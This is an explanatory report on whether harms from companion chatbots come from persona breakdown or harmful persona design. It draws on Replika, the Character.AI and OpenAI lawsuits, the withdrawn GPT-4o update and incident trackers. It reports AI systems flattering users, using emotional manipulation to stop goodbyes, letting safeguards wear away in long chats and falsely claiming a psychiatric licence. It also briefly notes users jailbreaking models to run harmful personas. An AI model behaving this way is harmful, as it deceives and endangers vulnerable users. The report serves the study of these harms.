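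Some participants, however, had given the assistant a different character themselves. One was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. Another repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play and asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot supplied a description of a mythic and sensuous woman, which the user pasted into one conversation after another, using it as a character card inside a general assistant. The chatbot failed to keep the persona OpenAI intended but kept the one the user wanted very well. Other participants devised greetings to check that they were still talking to the same companion.

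In another chat history, a user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. This is closer to persona drift, because the user does not seem to have asked for a romantic partner at the start. It is unclear from the published summary who first moved the conversation towards romance, and a coder would need to know that to classify the case.

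A high rate of praise might be the model's usual manner, as it was after GPT-4o's faulty update, rather than a change that built up during a conversation. Moore and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but they did not compare early and late replies within the same conversation, and they had no histories from unharmed users. Anyone with the logs could compare early and late replies by scoring how closely each one matches the character in the opening messages, but the team will not release the full histories, to protect the participants.

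Even a complete export has gaps. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch each time a user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept only one branch, so they could not see how many answers a user had rejected before getting a loving one. They also omitted hidden messages, which usually come from the system or its tools and can influence what the chatbot writes. These messages could have contained the best evidence of the character the company intended.

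### The removal of Replika's erotic role-play

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for all users without warning them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the removal to users' outrage at unwanted advances. Companions that used to flirt back now said they wanted to change the subject. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

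De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, and used language models to classify their mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the models had classed as sad, and judged that the sadness was about changes in the companion in 60 of them and about its complete loss in 40.

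Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721. The rate increased fivefold but was still below one post in 150, and nobody examined the people who wrote the posts. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts alone cannot establish causation.

The researchers therefore asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Some participants also read that they could go back to the original companion. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

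| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced the expected mourning but left it well above the level for an unchanged companion. In a further experiment with 302 users, even improvements increased expected mourning, which averaged 13.9 for an unchanged companion, 21.4 for one that understood language better, and 40.0 for one that could now be in love with hundreds of other users at once. Participants rated both new companions as more capable than the old one. These answers are predictions about an imagined event, but together with the Reddit posts they suggest that people react to losing a particular character as well as to losing a feature.

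Luka's change to Replika was deliberate, like OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, so from the company's point of view nothing had malfunctioned. The change fixed the design for users whom the romantic feature had harmed with unwanted advances, but users who had chosen a romantic partner lost the character they had set up.

The timing also affects the screenshots that Zhang and colleagues studied. Their data ends on 14 March 2023, after the removal and before the restoration, and the forums were unusually busy in those weeks. Some of the excerpts they coded as disregard may therefore reflect a new company rule rather than a lapse by the chatbot.

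Users disagree about what has changed when a chatbot seems to lose its character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes how people distinguish their companion from the platform that hosts it. Some believe the company is restraining an intact companion, while others believe the companion itself has changed. A forum complaint is therefore good evidence of distress but weak evidence that a persona was lost. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) discusses the Replika episode alongside #Keep4o, the users' protest against the removal of GPT-4o. It also cites research in which warning users before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feeling of loss, particularly if they were more attached.

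### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and two of the same co-authors later tested how companions respond when someone tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they had a GPT model play the user on six apps, including Character.AI. After the companion's fourth reply, the researchers sent an ordinary goodbye, such as a remark that it was time to log off, and recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In one, the companion implied that being left would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

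The brief conversations help distinguish breakdown from design. After four replies a persona has had little time to drift, so a plea to stay is probably part of the companion's ordinary behaviour. This supports the same reading of the clinging that Zhang and colleagues coded as control. The conclusion is firmer for an app with a single standard persona than for Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, where the researchers picked popular characters at random. On those platforms, the plea could come from the character's card or from the platform's model. A companion that carries on after a goodbye may have failed to detect it, which would be a limit of the model rather than a tactic.

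### How the samples distort the picture

The harm rate among Reddit screenshots depends on what people choose to post. Let r be the true share of conversations with harmful behaviour and s the number of times as likely a user is to post a harmful conversation as a harmless one. The share among the posts is then

r × s / (r × s + 1 − r)

If 1% of conversations were harmful and users were 41 times as likely to post those as other conversations, harmful behaviour would appear in about 29% of the posts, close to what Zhang and colleagues found. The figure would be the same if 10% of conversations were harmful and users were 3.7 times as likely to post them. It is impossible to tell from the screenshots which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured how much more likely users are to post harmful conversations.

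Collections of users' complaints probably also contain too many breakdowns and too few harms by design, however carefully researchers code them. People post what surprises them, and a companion that suddenly insults its user is more surprising than one that agrees, as usual, that skipping dinner is fine. A user who got the answer they wanted has no reason to complain. The Stanford-led sample has a related selection bias, because it includes only people who came to see their experience as harmful, or whose families did. Someone still convinced that a chatbot is a prophet would be unlikely to answer the survey.

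The chatbots in the logs are also old. Zhang and colleagues' data ends in March 2023, and Replika seems to have changed since then. Insults and dismissive replies were common in their screenshots, whereas nearly all the harmful replies in Juneja and Lomidze's 2026 tests were supportive. The two studies differ in their users and methods, but better models may have reduced lapses in character while leaving a character that agrees too readily.

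*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on the Stanford-led logs. It built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, then had the models write the next reply. The models still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. This is a severe test of how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, since the history contains another chatbot's earlier replies. It does not establish whether a current model would have led the user there if it had handled the conversation from the first message.

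## What court cases and company accounts show

Lawsuits could supply the system prompts, character cards and company plans that conversation logs usually lack, because each side can demand the other's documents before trial, in a process called discovery. But the best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot ended in a settlement, and most public information about it comes from the plaintiff's allegations and a judge's ruling on them.

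### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued in October 2024 over her son's death. The defendants were Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her account. The judge, Anne Conway, had to treat Garcia's allegations as true because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone had presented evidence.

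Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's store rating was then for ages 12 and over. He talked to a teacher character and to one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the Daenerys character.

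In the messages that Garcia singled out, the character stays in its role. When the boy told it that he would keep living for its sake, it asked him to stay faithful and not to take an interest in other women. In the last exchange, he hinted at his death and it replied as an affectionate lover would. A queen in a fantasy romance could plausibly write both replies, so under the persona test the harm would come from the design. The model may also have missed the hint in his last message, which would be a limit on its understanding and would need a different fix from the jealousy.

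It is harder to establish whose design it was. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that users have created millions of characters on the platform, but Conway did not record who wrote this one. Garcia claims that the company's programming and training data shape custom characters more than the text their creators write. If she is right, rewriting one character's text would change little. Her claim is consistent with the independent crisis tests on Character.AI, in which a bully character and a friend character did almost equally badly.

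Garcia's lawyers presented the whole case as one of design. When the suit was filed, the director of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two organisations representing her, said that "the deception is by design". Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* describes a brief in which Garcia argued that the defendants had designed a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would do these things. That wording would also cover a chatbot that lost its character, if the company should have expected it. "Design" in her pleadings therefore means the whole system, not only the character.

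### Defects in the app and expression within it

In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. The defendants said Character.AI was a service, so she had to decide whether it was a product to reach the product liability claims. Florida's product liability law gives cars and chairs among its examples of products, and courts have generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products. Conway cited earlier cases in which families blamed a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death and lost on this point.

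She also cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone. The injured person said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked and not about any idea it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's allegations:

| About expression | About the app |
|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with characters | No check on users' ages |
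| Characters' remarks about suicide | No way to report a problem |
| | Human mannerisms programmed into characters |
| | No way for users to exclude indecent content |

The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expression within it.

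The legal distinction between a chatbot's expression and defects in its app is different from the one between persona breakdown and persona-design harm. A jealous demand written into a character card is a fault in the persona's design, but a court could class it as expression and exclude it from product liability. A missing age check is a defect in the app but is unrelated to any character. If a judge allows a design-defect claim against a chatbot to proceed, a coder can infer that the judge saw a possible fault in the product, but not whether the chatbot kept its persona.

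Like the persona test, Conway's reasoning about cause compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the comparison is different for each alleged defect. With a working age check, a 14-year-old would have had no companion at all. Without programmed hesitation noises and an animation that imitates typing, he would have had a companion that seemed less human, and it is much less certain that this would have protected him.

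The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that a language model's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's question about whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

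That question may put chatbot companies in a difficult position. The more closely a reply follows a character that somebody wrote, the more easily a company can trace the reply to a human choice and call it expression. Calling the reply an unintended breakdown weakens that link. Conway did not address this, and the law is unsettled. The case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that similar claims against other media have failed for decades.

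Conway also let the negligence claims go ahead because the defendants had allegedly known of the risks and released the app anyway. In support, Garcia alleged, among other things, that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text. The claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived, as did the claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and aided its maker. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any such conduct had been directed at the son and not at Garcia.

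### The settlement and the cases still open

Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the companies also agreed to settle with families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused a death, and whether a chatbot's output is speech remained an open question. The card and system prompt behind the Daenerys character did not come out at a trial, which was the most likely way for them to become public, because documents exchanged in discovery usually stay private when a case settles.

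The May 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, but it still influences other cases. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as part of a trend in which courts focus on how software functions and was designed. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more such suits and warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

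Later plaintiffs have used similar language, but the events they describe differ:

- **Virginia.** Law360's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025) covers a family who say that Character.AI was marketed as safe for minors while its design decisions led a chatbot into sexual conversations with an 11-year-old. If the company did intend a product that was safe for children, the replies departed from that wish, even if they fitted the character.
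- **Kentucky.** The state sued in January 2026, and NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"* (2026), a syndicated report, describes the unredacted complaint it filed in October. The attorney general says that the company designed its products to entice children. One piece of his evidence, a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, describes a chatbot that had become aggressive.
- **Pennsylvania.** The state sued in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed there and gave a false licence number.

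The email in Kentucky's lawsuit reads like a report of persona breakdown, although the suit is about design. It could also be a complaint about a character written to turn nasty. It is unclear how the chats the state quotes came about, so a coder could not assign them a mechanism. The email would be more useful in a field for earlier warnings, since it suggests the company heard about such behaviour ten months before the state sued.

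In the Pennsylvania case, more than one answer may be right. If the character's card described it as a psychiatrist, the claim to be one would come from the design. The model probably invented the licence number to keep the part convincing. If the platform prohibited characters from posing as real professionals, the reply also broke that rule. As with the lighthouse keeper Marek, the answer depends on whose intention the coder uses.

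Character.AI's bankruptcy, which began on 12 October 2026, has complicated all the open cases. A US bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, though states can usually go on enforcing consumer-protection law. The company told the court it hoped to resolve all the claims together, including investigations by states and foreign regulators, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. In early December CNA still listed private lawsuits and official investigations as open. The company has asked to sell its assets free of all claims "to the fullest extent authorized" by bankruptcy law, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with claims over past harm may have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the platform's new owner.

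Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy case on 14 October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that a multistate investigation had found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The states also object that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The notice, as quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, alleges that the company marketed its chatbots "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This allegation concerns foreseeability and could be true whether the chatbots kept their characters or lost them.

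The sale will also determine who holds the evidence. Adults' chats would go to the buyer, and Infobae reports that, according to the states, the purchase contract would not require it to honour deletion requests after the sale. The states count more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million registered with an age under 18. The buyer would not receive the minors' accounts or data, and the company's sale announcement leaves open whether anyone will preserve them. Those records are the most relevant to the families' lawsuits. Users can still export their own chats, but normally without the company's instructions to the chatbot.

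### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. No one had given the chatbot a romantic character or sold it as a friend, but his parents argue that OpenAI made it act like a friend. They say its memory of personal details, its human-like warmth and its tendency to agree with the user were features chosen to keep people engaged, and that his death was a predictable result of those choices.

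The Raines' complaint is based on Adam's chat history and contains figures that outsiders rarely see. The Raines say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and the conversations continued. That failure to intervene is a fault in the product around the chatbot, and would be one even if every reply had been in character.

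OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the parents sued, without naming the family. It said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI called this a breakdown that it was working to prevent. It also said it aimed to be helpful, not to hold people's attention.

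In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but from May 2024 had told them not to end or change such a conversation. OpenAI's published rules from that time also required the model not to encourage self-harm and to direct people to help. A model that kept talking could therefore have been following one instruction while failing to follow another. If the two instructions were hard to satisfy together, that would be what ISO calls an insufficiency of specification.

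In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had misused the product in violation of its terms and had shown signs of risk before using it. OpenAI thus blamed neither the chatbot's design nor a breakdown. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. If so, the safeguards worked at least some of the time, but the count alone does not show whether the referrals stopped in later months.

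The two organisations that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. The plaintiffs in all seven blamed the harm on GPT-4o being too agreeable and said that OpenAI had released it too early. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs about her. Adams had not been using the chatbot, so the person harmed in a chatbot incident need not be its user.

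### Evidence that would decide between the two accounts

The Raines describe a chatbot that worked as OpenAI had built it, and OpenAI describes one whose safeguards wore away. These accounts predict different things, and someone with the full logs, the right version of the model and the company's documents could check them:

| Evidence | If safeguards broke down | If the design produced the harm |
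|---|---|---|
| Replies in the order they were written | Early replies direct the user to help and later ones do so less often | Agreement and intimacy are present from the start |
| A late message, sent again in a fresh conversation | The reply is usually safe | The reply is about as harmful as before |
| The same fresh conversation with stored memories added | The reply stays safe | The harmful reply returns |
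| Company documents from before the incident | Rules and tests call for the safe reply | Rules allow the harmful reply, or training rewards the traits behind it |

The second row is the most useful because an investigator can repeat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4o answers a late message harmfully in 20 of 100 attempts when it has the whole conversation and in 5 of 100 when the same message starts a fresh one. By the earlier formula for a departure's share of the risk, the long conversation accounts for 75% of the harmful replies. If the fresh conversation instead produced 16 harmful replies, the long conversation's share would fall to 20%.

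The third row matters because ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into the next. A person can open a new chat every evening and never reach the length at which OpenAI's safeguards weaken, while the stored memories bring back some of the earlier relationship. Capping conversation length, as Microsoft did with Bing, would not stop that.

The rising count of flagged messages in the complaint could mean that the chatbot was losing its safeguards, or that it was consistently agreeable while its user was getting worse.

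Both accounts could be correct. Warmth and memory may keep a distressed person talking until the safeguards fail, in which case the design would have created the conditions for the breakdown. On the persona test, the harmful replies count as breakdown by OpenAI's standard if its intended Assistant would have kept directing Adam to help. That classification does not count in OpenAI's favour. The company released a product whose safeguards were weaker in long conversations. It knew this by August 2025 at the latest, and the lawsuit depends partly on what it knew before April.

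### Why plaintiffs plead design

A lawyer seeking compensation for a chatbot's replies has good reason to call them a design problem, because the law compensates people hurt by a defective design and the manufacturing defect category fits chatbots poorly. Under Conway's reasoning, a claim about what a character said may fail even if a claim about the app's features survives. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), which two Texas families filed against Character.AI two months after Garcia sued, uses the same legal theories.

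Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate in September that the chatbots' memory builds a psychiatric profile of children. The Raines also list memory among ChatGPT's harmful features. Memory is a design choice, because somebody had to build it. Flattery is less clearly one, since a model can pick it up in training without anyone intending it, as OpenAI says happened with its withdrawn update. A plaintiff has little reason to separate design choices from unintended behaviour.

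Companies have the opposite incentive, and OpenAI goes further by claiming misuse, which puts the cause outside the product. Either side's label is therefore weak evidence of the mechanism. The details in a complaint, such as dates, message counts, the model's version and the feature settings, are more useful because they can often be checked later against logs. However, lawyers choose the passages they quote, and no court has tested most of them.

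### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's account of its flattering update describes causes in more detail than any of these lawsuits. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective but had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

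A second post in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained the training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies by combining several signals, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

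OpenAI went ahead with the release because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy before release. It later said that going ahead had been the wrong decision.

In its published specification, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users, so by that standard the updated GPT-4o had departed from its intended character, even though it had learned what its training signal rewarded. An incident coder could reasonably record this as a breakdown caused by a training decision. No outsider has verified OpenAI's account, but it is an unusually good source because the company admitted mistakes in its own process and users had already posted many examples of the behaviour.

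Adam Raine died two weeks before the update was released, so it cannot explain his death. But if the main signal had been holding flattery "in check", the tendency to flatter must already have existed. OpenAI's own account therefore gives some support to the Raines' description of GPT-4o as agreeable, though it doesn't show how strong the tendency was in earlier versions.

### The Italian fine on Replika's maker

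The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision in May. The case followed from the 2023 order that had led Luka to remove erotic role-play from Replika. In that order, the regulator noted that Luka presented Replika as able to improve users' moods and emotional wellbeing. Luka also said that minors were not allowed to use it.

The Garante found that in February 2023 Luka had no mechanism for checking users' ages, although its stated policy excluded minors. It also found that Luka had failed to identify a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had given them an inadequate privacy notice. The age checks Luka added later still had shortcomings. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

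The decision concerns data protection, so the Garante did not have to decide whether Replika had stayed in character. A romantic companion that flirts with a 13-year-old may be in character, and the failure is that the child could reach it. In a tracker, the fine would support an entry for missing access controls, which are neither a persona breakdown nor a harmful character.

Unlike the allegations against Character.AI and OpenAI, these findings come from an authority that could demand answers from the company and gave it a chance to respond. They are the firmest evidence in any of these cases of what a company did, but they cover the least of what its chatbot wrote.

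## How incident trackers and reporting rules classify the cases now

Incident trackers get most of their information from the press, so their editors usually have to classify cases without seeing the system prompts, character cards and company files that could settle whether a chatbot lost its character. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's incident monitor has a field for whether a chatbot kept its character. Both use categories that could record part of this information, and researchers have tried several others on the same kinds of incident.

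### The entries for Character.AI and Replika

An entry in the AI Incident Database has a short description, often editors' notes, and a sentence naming the system's alleged developer, its deployer (whoever put it in front of users) and the people it harmed. Entries can also carry labels from separate taxonomies. The main entries on Character.AI and Replika have labels from the MIT taxonomy, which sorts AI risks into seven subject domains and 23 subdomains. Three more fields cover the cause: which entity was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The database marks these labels as machine-classified.

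The AI Incident Database lists Sewell Setzer's death as *Incident 826*. *Incident 863* concerns a 17-year-old autistic boy in Texas whose mother says Character.AI chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and consider violence. Another entry covers Replika's unwanted sexual advances, and *Incident 975* covers at least 10,000 character bots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors.

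| Entry | Developer | Deployer | Subdomain | Main cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 826, Sewell Setzer | Character.AI and its two founders | Left blank | Overreliance and unsafe use | AI | Unintentional |
| Incident 863, Texas teenager | Character.AI | Character.AI | Exposure to toxic content | AI | Unintentional |
| Incident 456, Replika's advances | Replika | Replika | Exposure to toxic content | AI | Unintentional |
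| Incident 975, harmful character bots | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Character.AI, four similar platforms and unidentified online communities | Exposure to toxic content | Human | Intentional |

The two teenagers used the same app, and both mothers blame its characters, but their entries are in different subdomains. This is probably because the description of Sewell's case focuses on his attachment to a character, while the Texas description focuses on what the chatbots told the boy to do. A researcher who searched the database for overreliance would find only one of the two cases.

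The intent label is even less help with the persona test. The taxonomy defines it by whether the outcome was expected or unexpected when someone pursued a goal. In Sewell's case, romance was an expected result of talking to a romantic character but his death was not, so "unintentional" fairly describes the death. The label would fit his death equally well if a homework assistant had drifted into the same romance. Replika's advances also have this label, although they partly reflected the erotic role-play that Luka sold.

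The bots in *Incident 975* have the opposite labels because people created them to do harm. According to the news report behind the entry, Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, had found personas designed to promote anorexia, suicidal thoughts and paedophilia. The bots ran on a range of platforms, and some used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' programming interfaces. Users had "jailbroken" some of these models by finding prompts that got round the safety rules.

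The persona test gives two results for a jailbroken bot of this kind. If its author wanted an anorexia coach and it coached anorexia, it kept its intended character. It also left the Assistant persona that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had trained, so for the developer it was a breakdown that somebody caused on purpose. The entry has places for the developers and the platforms, but the characters' authors appear only as "unidentified online communities". "Human" and "intentional" describe those authors well, but the labels don't show whether a model's safeguards failed or a platform had none, and the repair differs between those cases.

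The editors mention personas in their descriptions. In Sewell's entry they write that the chatbot was "personified as a fictional Game of Thrones character" and that the lawsuit blames missing safeguards. Readers can judge the mechanism for themselves from these details, but they cannot filter or count entries by mechanism.

The fields for developer, deployer and victim also fit companions poorly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 474* records the sudden changes in Replika in February 2023 and lists Replika as developer, deployer and one of the parties harmed. Paying users complained that their companions forgot shared memories and rejected their sexual advances. The entry combines the refusals, which followed a new company rule, with the forgetting, which may have been a fault in the model. Another entry concerns people who abused their Replikas with slurs and violent role-play. The database's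 page for *Replika users* lists those users as the harmed party, since the only other candidate was a chatbot.

### Fields for goals and causes

In principle, the MIT fields could separate the two kinds of case. A coder could describe a persona breakdown as an unintended failure by an AI after deployment, and a harmful persona as a human decision made before deployment. But the timing field records the stage at which the risk occurs, and a chatbot can hurt its users only once they can talk to it, so all four entries are "post-deployment". The subject domains could also separate the cases, since one covers AI system safety, failures and limitations and another covers human-computer interaction. But none of the four entries is in the first domain, not even the one on Replika's advances.

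The fields also record how reports *present* a risk. If a lawyer persuades journalists that a company designed its chatbot to seduce children, the labels could change without any new evidence about the chatbot.

A second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), focuses on technical causes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* how its coders record what a system was for, which methods it used and what technical factors led to the failure. Because press reports are incomplete, coders can also mark a finding as known, likely or only possible.

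The goal field is the closest the database comes to recording a chatbot's intended character. A declaration of love serves the goal of a romantic Replika, which is companionship, but not Bing's goal, which was to help people search. A coder who filled in both goals would already have recorded the main difference between the cases. But the field does not distinguish a caring partner from a possessive one, because "companionship" describes both. GMF was built to record technical failures, which do not include a jealous sentence that a teenager typed into a character card.

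Few entries have these labels. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 188 had GMF labels and 214 had labels from a taxonomy of harms developed by CSET, the policy research centre at Georgetown. *Incident 826*, *Incident 863* and *Incident 975* have only the MIT labels.

The AI Incident Database's rules already rely on editors knowing something about causes. Paeth and colleagues note that many incidents repeat because a single model talks to millions of people, so the database groups near-copies as "variants". A variant must share a known incident's causes, harms and AI system. Without a label for the mechanism, an editor can compare the system and the harm but has to guess at the cause. The Character.AI entries show the difficulty. A Washington Post article about a girl whose mother discovered her chat logs appears among the reports for both Sewell's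 case and the Texas case. A separate entry, *Incident 1498*, covers an 11-year-old Character.AI user whom the same newspaper called "R".

### Fourteen ways to fail

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of failures in generative AI. The researchers collected 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms and every contributing failure.

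| Stage of the failure | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about the model's limits (3) |
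| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

An incident can have several failures, so the figures add up to more than 499.

The three design failures all concern the data and resources that go into a model, not the character that a company or user gives it. Someone coding a possessive companion would have to choose between "failure of safety guardrails", if the platform should have blocked the behaviour, and "unanticipated use", if the company had not expected people to fall in love with it. Neither fits a companion that behaves as its character card specifies, with the users it was made for.

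The label "failure to comply with contextual norms" fits persona breakdown better. It covers systems that do not meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. The persona test, however, is based on the intentions of whoever set the persona, which can differ from what the user expects. A general assistant that plays a lover at its user's request, as one did in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, meets the user's expectations but not the developer's, so a coder could reasonably leave the label out.

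Most incidents in the dataset harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes, whereas most companion cases harm the user. Of the 69 instances of psychological harm, 46 were sexualisation, and the psychological incidents caused by malicious use were largely pornographic images made without the subject's knowledge. Addiction and over-reliance appear once each. When categories are this rare, Cohen's kappa can be close to 0 even if coders agree on almost every incident, and a new persona label would have the same problem until the tracker had enough companion cases.

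When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. In their example, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This rule would affect companion cases more than most. Almost any devoted reply to a lonely person could end badly, so the rule would count many uneventful conversations as harms. It also wouldn't help a coder decide whether a chatbot had lost its character or was harmful by design. Li and colleagues treat the links they found between failures and harms as correlations.

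### "Use" and "malfunction" at the OECD

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An event needs only one of the three to qualify, so classifiers have no reason to choose carefully between use and malfunction, even though that distinction is much like the one between persona-design harm and persona breakdown. A companion that keeps its harmful character would hurt people through use, while an assistant that loses its character would hurt them through malfunction.

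The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically, and an AI system writes an explanation of why each one qualifies. The OECD warns that this information does not represent its official views. The entry for the study by Moore and colleagues is titled *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*. Its explanation is that the chatbots' use "has directly led to psychological harm", based on evidence that includes sycophantic support for delusions and a failure to discourage self-harm. Most of those messages came from a general assistant that was not meant to behave that way, so a coder who applied the persona test by OpenAI's standard would have classified much of this behavior as malfunction. The entry also records the harm (death and psychological harm), the people affected (consumers) and the system's task (chatbots and content generation).

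The monitor's explanations for companion cases are inconsistent with one another:

- **Sewell Setzer's death.** In *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), the explanation is that the chatbot offered companionship which the boy mistook for a real relationship, and that its use caused harm indirectly. In *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), an explanation for a story about the same lawsuit has the use leading to the harm directly.
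- **Replika's advances.** In *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023), the explanation attributes the harm to Replika's use and then treats the chatbot's behaviour as a malfunction.
- **The end of erotic role-play.** The monitor has two entries for this one decision by Luka, dated February and March 2023. The second links users' distress to the system's "altered behavior", which could describe either a fault or a new rule.

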